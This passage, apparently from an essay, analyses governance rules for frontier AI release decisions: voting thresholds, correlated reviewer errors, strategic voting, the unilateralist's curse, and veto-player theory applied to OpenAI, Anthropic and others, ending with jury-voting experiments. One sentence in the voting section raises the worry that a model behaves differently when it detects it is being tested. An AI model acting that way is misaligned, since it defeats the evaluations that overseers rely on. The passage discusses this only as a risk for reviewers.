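Nobody knows the cost ratio for a frontier model, but rough guesses show which rules are plausible. Suppose a wrongful hold costs $500 million in lost revenue and benefits, and a wrongful release has a one-in-ten chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. The expected cost of a wrongful release is then $20 billion, or 40 times the cost of a wrongful hold, and a four-of-five rule is best. If the disaster were certain, the ratio would be 400 and the same rule would still be best. Full unanimity would be best only if the harms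 were much larger, such as very many deaths, or if holds cost very little.

The share of unsafe models matters just as much. If half of all models were unsafe, unanimity would be best once the cost ratio passed 64. If only 1 percent were unsafe, the ratio would have to pass 6,336. So a company that makes its models safer before they reach the panel can reasonably require fewer votes for release, and one whose models are getting more dangerous should require more.

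The threshold should also account for how cautious the panel's members already are, so that their caution isn't counted twice. Suppose each member approves only 60 percent of safe models but 5 percent of unsafe ones. At a cost ratio of 100, the original panel should require four of five votes, but this more cautious panel should use majority rule, because each yes vote is stronger evidence that the model is safe.

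Sah and Stiglitz found that a larger committee should require more yes votes, but that the number should grow more slowly than the committee. When members are equally good at recognising safe and unsafe models, the odds that a model is safe depend only on the margin between yes and no votes. Four of five, five of seven and 12 of 21 all have a margin of three, so each is the best rule for its committee size over the same range of relative harm from the two errors. Five of seven releases 0.5 percent of unsafe models and holds 15 percent of safe ones, and both rates are lower than under four of five. A company with two more independent reviewers available would gain more from adding them than from requiring unanimity among five.

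Giving members equal votes wastes information if they differ in skill. A vote from a member who is right 95 percent of the time should change the odds by a factor of 19, slightly more than the combined factor of 16 (4 × 4) from two members who are each right 80 percent of the time. If those two vote yes and the more accurate member votes no, the no vote should therefore prevail, but it loses under a simple majority count.

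The consent rule is harder to model because it depends on what happens after someone objects. Suppose any member who thinks the model is unsafe objects, and the group examines each objection, correctly dismissing half of the false alarms but wrongly dismissing a tenth of the valid objections. The group would then release 0.17 percent of unsafe models and hold 41 percent of safe ones. Both error rates fall between those of the four-of-five rule and unanimity. If 10 percent of models are unsafe, this consent rule does better than any rule requiring a fixed number of votes when a wrongful release is about 260 to 1,700 times as harmful as a wrongful hold. It does better only because examining objections adds information, so the advantage disappears if the chair dismisses them at random or to keep to a launch date.

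### When everyone makes the same mistake

All these figures assume that members make errors independently, which is the least realistic assumption for a panel inside one company. Its members probably read the same test results from one evaluation team. If the tests miss a dangerous capability, all five members may miss it too.

Suppose the five members judge independently half the time, and the other half they all rely on a single shared signal that is right 80 percent of the time. When they share a signal, they all vote the same way, so every rule is wrong as often as one person would be. The chance of wrongful release under unanimity is then half of 20 percent plus half of 0.03 percent, or about 10 percent, compared with 0.03 percent when the members always judge independently.

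| Rule | Unsafe models released | Safe models held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person decides alone | 20% | 20% |
| Majority | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Four of five | 10.3% | 23% |
| Unanimity to release | 10.0% | 44% |

Unanimity loses almost all of its extra protection here. It stops only about 3 more of every 100 unsafe models than majority rule does, and it still more than triples the wrongful holds. No voting rule can bring wrongful releases below 10 percent in this case, because half the time the members all share a single judgment.

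The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can vote without influencing each other and still err together, because of shared evidence, shared methods and concepts, or even a noisy room. Influence can also cause shared errors. In one classic model, each of the other members copies an opinion leader's judgement with some probability. A secret ballot helps prevent this copying if the members vote before the leader speaks, but it does nothing about a faulty test that everybody trusts.

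The problem also limits how accurate large groups can be. When evidence is sometimes misleading, adding members still improves a majority's accuracy, but only up to a ceiling equal to the probability that the evidence points the right way plus half the probability that it points neither way. If one in ten unsafe models behaves perfectly during testing and dangerously afterwards, hiring another hundred people to read the results won't help much, but a second team running different tests might.

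Correlated errors can also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence of safety than a divided one. On the panel that shares a signal half the time, a 5–0 vote for release is only 5.6 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, because it may reflect one opinion repeated five times. A 4–1 vote can happen only when members judge independently, so it is 64 times as likely for a safe model. With 10 percent of models unsafe, the odds of safety are about 51 to 1 after a 5–0 vote and 576 to 1 after a 4–1 vote. If a wrongful release is 100 times as harmful as a wrongful hold, the company should release a model after a 4–1 vote but hold it after a 5–0 vote. Even a 2.5 percent chance of a shared signal would make a 5–0 vote weaker evidence than a 4–1 vote.

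Under Talmudic law, the ancient court of the Sanhedrin applied something like this reasoning, acquitting a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* explains the rule as a defence against a ruler who controls the judges. A controlled court convicts unanimously whether or not the defendant is guilty, so a single dissent suggests that the judges were free. The court also had its junior judges vote first so that they could not defer to their seniors.

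An AI company would be unwise to copy the acquittal rule, because management could easily arrange a token dissent. But the company could copy the order of voting and treat quick agreement on a difficult model as a reason to check whether everyone relied on the same test.

Discussion spreads evidence, so each member probably judges better, but it also leaves members relying on the same sources. A committee that collected written judgements before the meeting and final votes after it would keep a record of members' independent views and still benefit from discussion.

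### Voting against one's own evidence

The calculations so far also assume that members vote as their own evidence suggests. A member who wants the group to get the right answer may have a reason to vote against it.

Suppose the panel must be unanimous to release a model, and all members consider a wrongful release 40 times as bad as a wrongful hold. One member has seen a worrying test result. Her vote changes the outcome only if the other four vote yes. If they do, and they are voting sincerely, four members found the model safe and only she found it unsafe. The odds that the model is safe are then 576 to 1, well above 40 to 1, so she should disregard her own result and vote yes.

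Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer developed this argument for criminal juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). They concluded that requiring unanimity to convict can lead to more wrongful convictions than majority rule, because jurors with doubts assume that the others know better.

But if every worried member always reasoned this way, all five would vote yes whatever they had seen, and the others' votes would no longer be a reason to ignore one's own evidence. The theory therefore predicts that worried members vote yes only some of the time. In equilibrium, where no one can do better by changing strategy alone, a worried member votes yes just often enough that the odds when her vote is decisive are exactly 40 to 1. On the five-member panel, if everyone follows the same strategy, worried members vote yes 27 percent of the time.

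| Rule (wrongful release 40 times as costly) | Unsafe models released | Safe models held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity, sincere votes | 0.03% | 67% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 1.2% | 55% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 26% |

Strategic voting makes unanimity about 40 times as likely to release an unsafe model. Unanimity then makes both errors more often than four of five, even though a company would adopt it to be safer. Under four of five, members here can simply vote sincerely. A member's vote is decisive when the others split 3–1 for release. Given that split, a worrying result brings the odds that the model is safe to 36 to 1, which justifies a no, and a reassuring result brings them to 576 to 1, which justifies a yes. Members can generally vote sincerely when a company has chosen the best threshold given how bad each error would be, which is a good reason to avoid a threshold that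 is much too strict.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several reasons to doubt that people really vote like this. The reasoning may be too demanding, discussion beforehand may make it unnecessary, and people may care about voting honestly for its own sake. The last reason seems strong for a safety reviewer, who might one day have to explain to an investigator why she approved a model that failed her own test. But a less formal version of this reasoning ("four good colleagues are happy, so I'm probably wrong") is very common. Laboratory experiments have tested the theory directly.

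The more serious objection is that the model leaves out discussion, even though real panels talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) added limited communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial when they can't agree, both features of real trials. With either addition, Coughlan identified general conditions under which jurors vote sincerely and unanimity performs better than any other rule.

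The possibility of a mistrial gives a doubtful juror a reason to vote honestly. One dissent causes a mistrial when the other jurors all favour conviction, but so does one mistaken vote to convict when they all favour acquittal. A release panel could create the same incentive by requiring unanimity both to release a model and to shelve it, and ordering more tests whenever the members disagree.

Communication helps in a simpler way. Suppose the five members hold a straw poll, an informal vote before the real one, and it shows four reassuring results and one worrying result. Since all five accept the same cost ratio of 40, they now all want to release the model, including the member with the worrying result. They vote yes unanimously, so the unanimity rule gives the same outcome as a four-of-five rule would. But this works only if members answer the straw poll honestly, and Coughlan found that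 they do so only if their preferences are close enough.

In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) allowed any form of communication before the vote. They proved that every rule short of unanimity then has the same set of possible equilibrium outcomes, so a simple majority can produce whatever a five-sixths majority can. Unanimity can produce only some of these outcomes. In their proof, the members settle on a decision during discussion and then all vote for it. Under any non-unanimous rule, no one can change the result by switching their vote alone, so no one has a reason to. Under unanimity, a single member can still block the agreed decision by switching their vote.

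Voting rules may still matter once people talk. The theorem covers what groups could do in equilibrium, and two groups with different rules may settle on different outcomes from the same set. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) points out that the proof depends on everyone voting the same way because everyone else does. Gerardi and Yariv show that, under fairly weak restrictions on preferences, this doesn't require members to vote against their own interests. Still, a reviewer who disagrees with an emerging decision may well vote no and have it recorded, even if her vote changes nothing.

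Austen-Smith and Feddersen also studied committees of three with more limited communication, in which members each make one public statement simultaneously. Gerardi and Yariv summarise that work as finding that committees shared more information and made fewer errors under majority rule than under unanimity. Feddersen likewise told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. When members' interests partly conflict, honest talk can fail under every rule. Odora proves this in *Deliberation and Voting* for sufficiently large electorates, though a panel of five is a different case.

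Much of this theory treats discussion as cheap talk, meaning statements that members can make without penalty and that nobody can check. A safety panel can often check its members' claims. A reviewer who says that a filter failed can show the others the transcript, and they can rerun the test. Under unanimity, supporters of release then have to answer her evidence or lose the vote, so the rule may encourage disclosure where the evidence is easy to check. It probably helps less with concerns that nobody can demonstrate, such as a suspicion that the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

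### When any one member can release

Suppose instead that any member can release the model alone. On the five-member panel, an unsafe model stays unreleased only if all five recognise the danger, so its chance of release is 67 percent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even when everyone is careful and wants the best for the world, because the person who acts is the one who most overestimates the benefits.

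The model assumes that each member judges an action's value with a random error that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the action's harm equals the typical error (one standard deviation), a person deciding alone takes it about 16 percent of the time. If any of four people can act alone, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent, and it rises as the group grows.

The curse also applies when any one member can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. When release requires unanimity, the most pessimistic member decides, which is why this rule holds back 67 percent of safe models.

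Few companies would let a single reviewer release a model alone, but when several companies have similar models, any one company can release its own without the others' agreement. Suppose five companies each have a similar dangerous model and a five-member panel that votes by majority. If each panel has a 5.8 percent chance of mistakenly approving release, and all the panels judge independently, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one company releases its model. If every company instead requires four of five votes for release, that chance falls to 3.3 percent. Real companies' errors are probably correlated, which would reduce these figures, but a company whose rivals have similar models still has a reason to be stricter than it would be alone.

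That is almost the opposite of the exceptions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, which can make release easier after a rival has released something comparable. The two ideas are compatible because they apply at different times. While every company is holding back, the first to release should worry that it has misjudged the danger. Once a rival has released an equally dangerous model, another release may add much less harm.

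Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse. People can share their evidence. Each person can also require stronger evidence before acting, by asking what they would believe if everyone else had decided against it. In one version of the model, where the action's value is uncertain, the estimated benefit needed to justify acting is 0.54 times the typical error with two people and equal to it with four. The group can hold a majority vote, which under the model's assumptions does almost as well as an all-knowing decision-maker. It can even let the tallest person decide. This removes the bias towards action, because height is unrelated to optimism, but leaves the decision subject to one person's errors.

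History is the most awkward evidence against this advice. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, makes this record its main argument. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential, so that some unilateral action improved the balance.

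Both sides have a point, but the argument from history applies less well to publishing a model's weights than to most inventions. A society that tolerates many small experiments can drop the bad ones, but it can't withdraw weights that thousands of people have copied. The same argument supports letting one employee speak out about a danger, which is also unilateral but usually does much less harm if the employee is wrong.

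### What an executive needs to match a committee

The single-executive rule did badly in the first table because the executive had only one person's evidence. An executive who hears from the panel can do much better. Suppose five advisers honestly report whether they think the model is safe. The executive can calculate the odds that it is safe, as above, and release it when those odds exceed the ratio of the harm from releasing an unsafe model to the harm from holding back a safe one. If that ratio is 40, the executive will release the model when four advisers say it is safe and hold it when only three do, as the best voting rule would.

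The executive can also change the standard from one release to the next. A cost ratio of 20 might suit a hosted model that the company can switch off, and a ratio of 1,000 might suit published weights. The right threshold would then be a majority for the hosted model and unanimity for the weights. A company that applied the same voting rule to both would get one of them wrong, so it would need separate rules for different kinds of release.

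Advisers can give an executive their evidence as well as their votes. Suppose four advisers find the model safe and the fifth objects because of a test that is right 99 percent of the time. The odds that the model is safe are then only about 23 to 1. If releasing an unsafe model is 40 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the executive should hold it, although a four-of-five voting rule would release it. Bostrom and colleagues use this pooling of everyone's information as the benchmark for the simpler methods in their model.

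The executive can match the best voting rule only by knowing how the advisers divided. An executive who hears only that "the group recommends release" can't distinguish a 3–2 vote from a 5–0 vote. At a cost ratio of 100, following such recommendations would produce about twice the average loss of seeing the count and requiring four of five advisers to favor release. OpenAI's Appendix B has this weakness because it doesn't require anyone to pass a minority's view to the chief executive.

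The advisers must also be honest, which is harder to arrange. An adviser who thinks the chief executive is too eager to launch may exaggerate a concern, while one who wants to be reappointed may play it down. The executive could try to correct for both, but can't easily tell an exaggerated concern from a justified one.

Even with perfect reports, the executive has to weigh the possible harms properly. Suppose a wrongful release would do society 200 times as much harm as a wrongful hold, but would do the company only 20 times as much, because outsiders would bear most of the harm. An executive who counts only the harm to the company will release a model after a 3–2 report, when release should require at least four yes votes. The company would then wrongly release 5.8 of every 1,000 models instead of 0.7. Replacing the executive with a committee of five doesn't by itself correct this mistake,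 because members appointed by the same executive and paid in the same shares might also make it.

Finally, the executive has to combine all this information correctly, allowing for how far the advisers' judgements overlap. Sah and Stiglitz's model assumes that sharing everything and reprocessing it centrally is difficult or impossible, so each member passes on only a yes or a no. Under a voting rule, someone only has to count the votes. An executive with a deadline, a thick report and a strong opinion of the AI model may rely mostly on that opinion, and the error rates would then go back towards 20 percent.

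## What veto-player theory predicts

When a chief executive and a safety officer agree on the size of a risk but not on how long to wait before release, more testing won't settle their disagreement. Veto-player theory deals with such conflicts of aims. Political scientists developed it to explain why some governments pass major laws easily and others hardly ever do.

### Veto players and the winset

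*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) compares governments by counting their veto players, the actors who must agree before the status quo can change. An ordinary law in the United States needs the agreement of three (the House, the Senate and the president), unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the president's veto. In Greece, it needs only Parliament's agreement.

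The "winset" is the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. If the winset is empty, nothing can change, and if it is small, big changes are impossible. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but can't enlarge it. The winset also tends to shrink as the veto players' aims move further apart.

Tsebelis gives the European Union as an example. For years every government in its Council of Ministers could block a proposal. After the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, the Council passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

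Tsebelis (2002) concedes in a note to *Veto Players* that "winset of the default outcome" would be more accurate than "winset of the status quo", because members compare a proposal with whatever happens if it fails. In a legislature the default is usually the existing law, but at an AI company it may be either holding the model back or launching it.

### Ten weeks of safeguards

Suppose a company must choose how many weeks, from 0 to 10, to spend on extra safeguards before releasing a model. The chief executive wants 2 weeks, the safety officer 6 and a board committee 8, and each prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal. The chief executive makes one proposal, which takes effect only if all three accept it. Otherwise the default applies.

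A member who wants *x* weeks will accept a proposal of *y* weeks over a default of *d* weeks if *y* is closer than *d* to *x*, that is, if |*y* − *x*| < |*d* − *x*|.

| Member | Wants | Accepts instead of a ten-week hold | Accepts instead of shipping at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | 2 weeks | Anything under 10 | Between 0 and 4 |
| Safety officer | 6 weeks | Between 2 and 10 | Anything over 0 |
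| Board committee | 8 weeks | Between 6 and 10 | Anything over 0 |

If the default is a ten-week hold, all three accept only proposals between 6 and 10 weeks, so the chief executive proposes just over 6. Without the committee's veto, the range widens to 2–10 weeks, and the chief executive gets just over 2. The committee's veto therefore adds about four weeks of safeguards.

If the default is to ship at once, the chief executive proposes a 2-week delay and gets it, whether or not the committee has a veto. A committee with a veto would not use it, because the model would then ship immediately, which the committee likes even less.

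The safety officer's veto changes little. If the committee also has a veto, the officer's adds nothing, because the committee rejects everything the officer would reject. Without the committee's veto, the officer gets a delay barely longer than the two weeks the chief executive wanted. The officer prefers six weeks, so two weeks is as bad as the default ten-week hold, and anything slightly over two weeks would be better. If the default were eight weeks, the officer could insist on just over four.

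Under what Tsebelis calls the absorption rule, a veto player whose aims lie between those of the others has no effect on the winset. Suppose a fourth member wants 4 weeks. This member would accept anything under 10 weeks to avoid the long hold, and anything between 0 and 8 weeks to avoid shipping at once. The results are still just over 6 weeks and exactly 2 weeks, respectively. A company could therefore give vetoes to a dozen moderate executives without making its releases any more cautious.

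It is harder to tell whose position lies between the others' when the decision covers several issues, such as the length of the delay and who gets access. A member who wants a four-week delay but also insists on limiting the model to vetted customers may not hold a middle position, so that member's veto could affect the outcome.

Defaults in the middle of the scale are hard to move. If the company has announced a launch in three weeks, the chief executive wants to shorten the wait and the other two want to lengthen it. Any change would make at least one of them worse off, so the launch stays at three weeks. The same is true of any default from two to eight weeks.

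### Harder to release or harder to pause

A veto protects the default, whatever it is. Suppose a training run is already under way, and let the weeks in the example be the length of a pause. The default is now zero, and the committee wants a pause of 8 weeks. Under unanimity it gets just under 4, because the chief executive would rather continue the run than accept a longer pause. Under majority rule it gets all 8, with the safety officer's vote.

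The next table gives the result for each possible proposer.

| Who proposes | Default 10 weeks, unanimity | Default 10 weeks, majority | Default 0 weeks, unanimity | Default 0 weeks, majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | Just over 6 | Just over 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety officer | Just over 6 | 6 | Just under 4 | 6 |
| Board committee | 8 | 8 | Just under 4 | 8 |

If the chief executive proposes, unanimity adds four weeks of caution when the default is to hold, but none when the default is to continue. If one of the others proposes a pause, unanimity shortens the pause by two to four weeks. So a company that wants caution in both cases should require agreement to release a model, but let a majority, or even one person, stop a training run.

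Under a single-executive rule, every entry would be 2. Consent is harder to place in the table because preferring eight weeks to six doesn't count as an objection. To object, the committee would have to identify some harm a shorter delay would cause, such as leaving a particular filter untested. If it could, it would have a veto. Otherwise, the chief executive would get roughly what majority rule allows.

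The committee also needs a rule for its own vote. Suppose its five directors want 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10 weeks, and the default is a ten-week hold. If three votes are enough, the chief executive needs the director who wants 8 and proposes just over 6 weeks, as before. If four votes are required, the chief executive must propose just over 8 weeks. If all five are required, the director who wants 10 weeks rejects every alternative and the ten-week hold stands. If the default is instead to ship at once, the chief executive gets 2 weeks under all three rules.

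Absences can unintentionally raise the voting threshold. Tsebelis points out that when a rule requires a majority of all members and a third are absent, a proposal needs three-quarters of those present. If a committee of six requires four votes and two directors step aside over conflicts of interest, each of the other four has a veto.

### Whoever writes the proposal

The proposer, or agenda-setter, can have as much influence as the voting rule. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied this power in local referendums on public spending. For example, a school superintendent proposes a budget, and voters can accept it or fall back on an amount fixed by law. They can't propose a smaller budget. If the fallback is no money, many voters will approve more than they want to spend, because the alternative is worse. When voters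 want more than the fallback, a lower fallback lets the superintendent get a larger budget.

Oregon later provided a test. Before 1987, the fallback budget for its school districts was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for a large budget by threatening a low one.

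By the same logic, a harsher default can weaken the cautious side at an AI company. In the example, a ten-week hold gets the committee just over 6 weeks of safeguards. If we extend the scale, a twelve-week hold gets it just over 4 weeks and a fourteen-week hold just over 2, because the committee now badly wants to avoid the default too. Romer and Rosenthal similarly argued that making government agencies justify their budgets from zero could strengthen an agency whose work legislators couldn't bear to lose.

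This depends on the committee disliking a long hold. The threat of a fourteen-week hold won't sway directors who would happily wait a year. But directors who also worry about revenue may do better with a short, renewable hold than with an indefinite one.

A veto is also a poor substitute for the right to propose. Tsebelis traces this idea to the Roman historian Livy, who wrote that the tribunes of the plebs could only protest by veto while their opponents held executive power. A safety officer who can only approve or reject the product team's plan is in a similar position. If the officer could propose the safeguards and the release date, they would have more influence with the same formal veto, at least when the default is to ship.

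### The cost of getting agreement

The analysis so far assumes that bargaining takes no time or effort. An Independent Institute review of Tsebelis's book links his work on veto players to the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who did take these into account. In their account, a person choosing a rule in advance should consider both the harm they expect when others overrule them and the time and effort of reaching agreement.

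In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) argue that requiring more people to agree lowers the cost to members of decisions made against their will, but raises the cost of reaching a decision. The first cost falls to zero at unanimity, because nobody can then act against a member's will. The second rises steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs.

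Suppose a member of a five-person panel expects the costs below, in arbitrary units.

| Votes needed | Cost of being overruled | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| 4 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 5 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Four votes is best here. If decisions could harm members much more, unanimity might be worth its drawbacks. Buchanan and Tullock recommend a rule close to unanimity for decisions that could severely harm an individual. They also think a group should use different rules for different kinds of decision.

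Under unanimity, each voter can hold out for most of the gains because nobody else can supply the missing vote. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the same book, gives the example of towns where 20 percent of nearby owners can block a change to the permitted use of a property. Getting consent from 80 percent of owners is much easier than getting it from all of them, because an applicant who faces an unreasonable demand can turn to another neighbour.

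A company creates the same problem when it gives a veto to a named officer. That officer can hold out for a bigger budget or a favour on another project, whereas no single reviewer can do so if the chief executive needs approval from any four of five. The economic argument for the single-executive rule is that a single decider avoids this bargaining.

Buchanan and Tullock suggest another remedy, breaking a large bargain into small ones so that people gain less by holding out at each step. A staged release does this, since people who can't agree on a worldwide launch may agree on a hundred test customers, then a thousand.

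However, their trade-off leaves out most of the people at risk from a frontier model. Unanimity protects everyone who has a vote, but the public has no vote on a company's release panel. Adding an outsider with different aims would protect the public more than requiring five insiders to agree instead of four.

### Counting the companies' veto players

To count veto players, Tsebelis starts with the bodies whose agreement the rules require. If a stable coalition controls one of those bodies, he counts the coalition's members instead. He then removes anyone whose veto would block only changes that the others would block anyway.

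| Company | Veto players over a release | Others with a role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1: chief executive or delegate | Safety Advisory Group advises; Safety and Security Committee can halt; board can reverse |
| Anthropic, ordinary case | 2 if both officers must approve | Board and Trust learn of the decision afterwards |
| Anthropic, case resting largely on rivals' risks | Up to 4: both officers, board and Trust | Outside reviewers comment |
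| Google DeepMind | At least 1: a governance body | Unclear |
| Microsoft | 1: responsible executive officers or delegates | Staff recommend |
| Meta and Amazon | 1 each: senior leaders as a group | Unclear |
| xAI | Unknown | Unclear |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, and OpenAI's ban on "filibusters" denies it the power to delay. That power can matter even without a veto. Tsebelis notes that Britain's House of Lords, which cannot veto most laws, has killed some by holding them up until an election.

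The Safety and Security Committee comes closer to being a veto player. It isn't strictly one, because it can halt a release but doesn't have to approve it. But if it knew about every release in time and could act immediately, the chief executive would have to offer something it preferred to a halt, just as if it had a veto. It might get even more than a veto would give it, since it can require safety measures and could order eight weeks of them. In practice, its power depends on how early it hears of a release.

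The safety committee's membership matters as much as its powers, because a committee that shares the chief executive's aims does not add a veto player. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees by dismantling the old*, reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, would lead the new committee. By September 2024 Altman had left the committee and Zico Kolter had become chair, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. That change probably did more for the committee's independence than a stronger charter would have with Altman still as chair.

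OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also appears to set a cautious default. If a model's remaining risk is unacceptable, the company won't deploy it until further safeguards reduce that risk enough. But, as under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive has the main say in whether the risk is acceptable.

At Anthropic, the number of veto players depends heavily on the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the chief executive picks an officer who shares his views, the two count as one veto player. Appointment doesn't guarantee this, because people change their minds in office and some take the job seriously enough to oppose the person who appointed them.

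The number of veto players can rise to four when the case for release rests largely on a comparison with rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the board and the Trust as having to approve any decision that rests "partly" on this comparison, a lower bar than the "major role" in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. But if the board and the Trust want much the same thing, requiring both approvals constrains release little more than requiring one.

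When Anthropic changes the policy itself, the two officers set the agenda, the board can veto their proposal, and the old policy stays in force if it does. As with the Oregon school budgets, the worse the directors consider the old policy, the more freely the officers can choose its replacement.

Some people and groups can block a decision even though the rules don't mention them. Tsebelis allows for this in coalition governments, where a party may be politically necessary even when the others don't need its votes. OpenAI's staff and investors showed similar power in November 2023, when their pressure helped reverse the board's dismissal of Altman. The US government also had this kind of power in June 2026, during the outage of Anthropic's Fable.

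Investors can probably block a long pause more easily than a release, since a company will soon need their money once it stops earning. A cloud provider can block a release by refusing to host the model, unless another provider will take it. During a pause, it can threaten to give the idle computing capacity to someone else. A few key engineers may be able to stop a launch by refusing to work on it, while a larger group of staff who want to ship can resist a pause by threatening to join a competitor. Anthropic's outside reviewers cannot block either decision, but the company wants their judgements to carry weight with employees and the public, who might be able to.

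### How the theory has fared in politics

Tsebelis tested his theory on labour laws in sixteen European countries. Governments passed fewer significant laws where the veto players' aims were further apart, even after he allowed for how long each government lasted and how far its views differed from its predecessor's. But countries with many veto players passed more laws in total, including minor ones. A company with many approvers might likewise produce many small policy updates and very few large ones.

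Studies of public debt provide a sharper test. Tsebelis argues that having many veto players preserves whatever pattern already exists, while some economists argue that it causes deficits, because each player demands spending for its own supporters. Robert Franzese's data on rich countries fit Tsebelis's account. Italy and Switzerland both had many veto players, but Italy, which had high debt, kept running large deficits, while Switzerland, which had low debt, kept its deficits low. Daniel Treisman found a similar pattern for inflation across 87 countries. If the pattern also holds for companies, extra vetoes would preserve a company's existing habits, whether careful or careless.

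The United States is the difficult case for the theory. David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many significant laws when one party controlled the government as when the parties shared control. Tsebelis replies that the filibuster explains this, because a large minority of senators can block a bill either way. That is plausible, but it is an explanation after the fact, and the theory is hard to disprove if its defenders can change the count of veto players whenever a prediction fails.

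Most of this evidence is also correlational, and countries differ in many ways besides their veto players. Tsebelis describes the data on bureaucrats and judges as less reliable than the data on laws and budgets. The Oregon study is more convincing on its narrower point, because the fallback changed while the districts stayed the same.

### Why a company is not a parliament

A veto is less secure when its holder is easy to remove. A chief executive may be able to replace a safety officer in an afternoon, whereas a prime minister can't easily abolish the upper house. In the example, replacing an officer who wants 6 weeks with one who wants 3 has no immediate effect while the committee keeps its veto. It becomes dangerous if the company also removes the committee, or if the default changes.

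Companies can also rewrite their rules. OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium risk" before it added its exception for rivals' releases in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI uses the same procedure to decide on releases and to change its framework, whereas a legislature usually needs a much larger majority to change its constitution than to pass a law.

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law sets the fallback and the proposer can't change it. A chief executive often can change it, by announcing a launch date or signing a contract with a large customer. In the example, changing the fallback from a ten-week hold to immediate release lets the chief executive avoid more than four weeks of safeguards, even though nobody loses a formal veto. For a board, controlling what management publicly promises about dates may matter more than keeping the right to approve releases.

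Tsebelis also excludes side payments, because almost any outcome becomes possible if members can trade favours across issues. Such trades are common inside companies. The safety officer might accept two weeks now in return for more staff next year, which could even be better for safety overall. Predictions as exact as "just over 6 weeks" therefore shouldn't be taken literally.

The theory also takes the available proposals as given, although somebody has to develop the safeguards. Hirsch and Shotts model proposals that take work to develop, and find that veto players affect how much work goes into them as well as which ones pass. Engineers may put less effort into a plan that they expect someone to block. But a product team that needs the safety officer's approval might build a better filter to get it, and then the committee that wanted eight weeks might be satisfied with three.

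## What experiments on group decisions found

Both the mathematics of committee error and veto-player theory rest on assumptions about how people behave when they have a vote. Economists and psychologists have tested some of these assumptions by giving similar groups the same problem under different decision rules. The rule made a large difference when group members couldn't talk, and a much smaller one when they could. But in discussion, groups tend to overlook facts that only one member knows.

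### Voting without discussion

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, 2000) tested the prediction that jurors under a unanimity rule vote against their own evidence. Each participant privately saw one ball from a hidden jar, and the ball's colour matched the jar's 70 percent of the time. Groups of three or six then voted on which jar it was. Some groups decided by majority, while others needed a unanimous vote to choose the colour that stood for "guilty". Everyone in a group earned more if the group was right.

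Participants did vote strategically. Under unanimity, those whose own ball pointed to "innocent" still voted "guilty" more than a third of the time in groups of three, and nearly half the time in groups of six. Yet unanimous groups wrongly chose "guilty" less often than majority groups, the opposite of what the theory predicted. A few people who stuck to their own evidence were enough to prevent most of the wrongful verdicts. For a release panel, this suggests that requiring unanimity to release does protect against wrongful release, even if some members vote for release despite their doubts.

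Some groups held a straw poll first. Most participants reported their ball truthfully in the poll and took the result into account when they voted. They had little reason to lie, since everyone wanted the same outcome.

### A "no" that doesn't block

A larger experiment, reported in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016), clearly showed the drawback of unanimity. In groups of nine, 864 students at the University of Bonn played 50 rounds of a similar game without talking. The blue jar can stand for a safe model and the red jar for an unsafe one. The two jars were equally likely, and the group's decision was "red" unless "blue" got enough votes.

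Under majority rule and unanimity, students could vote only for blue or red. Under a third rule, majority with veto, they could vote blue, vote red or veto. The group chose blue if most votes were for blue and nobody vetoed.

The experiment also varied the evidence. In the first setting, each ball matched its jar 70 percent of the time. In the second, the blue jar held 99 blue balls and one red, while the red jar held 30 red and 70 blue, so a red ball was a rare but serious warning. A single red ball made the red jar more likely, by about 1.9 to 1, even if the other eight members all saw blue.

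| Rule | Wrong decisions, ordinary evidence | Wrong decisions, one warning is decisive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Unanimity for blue | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |

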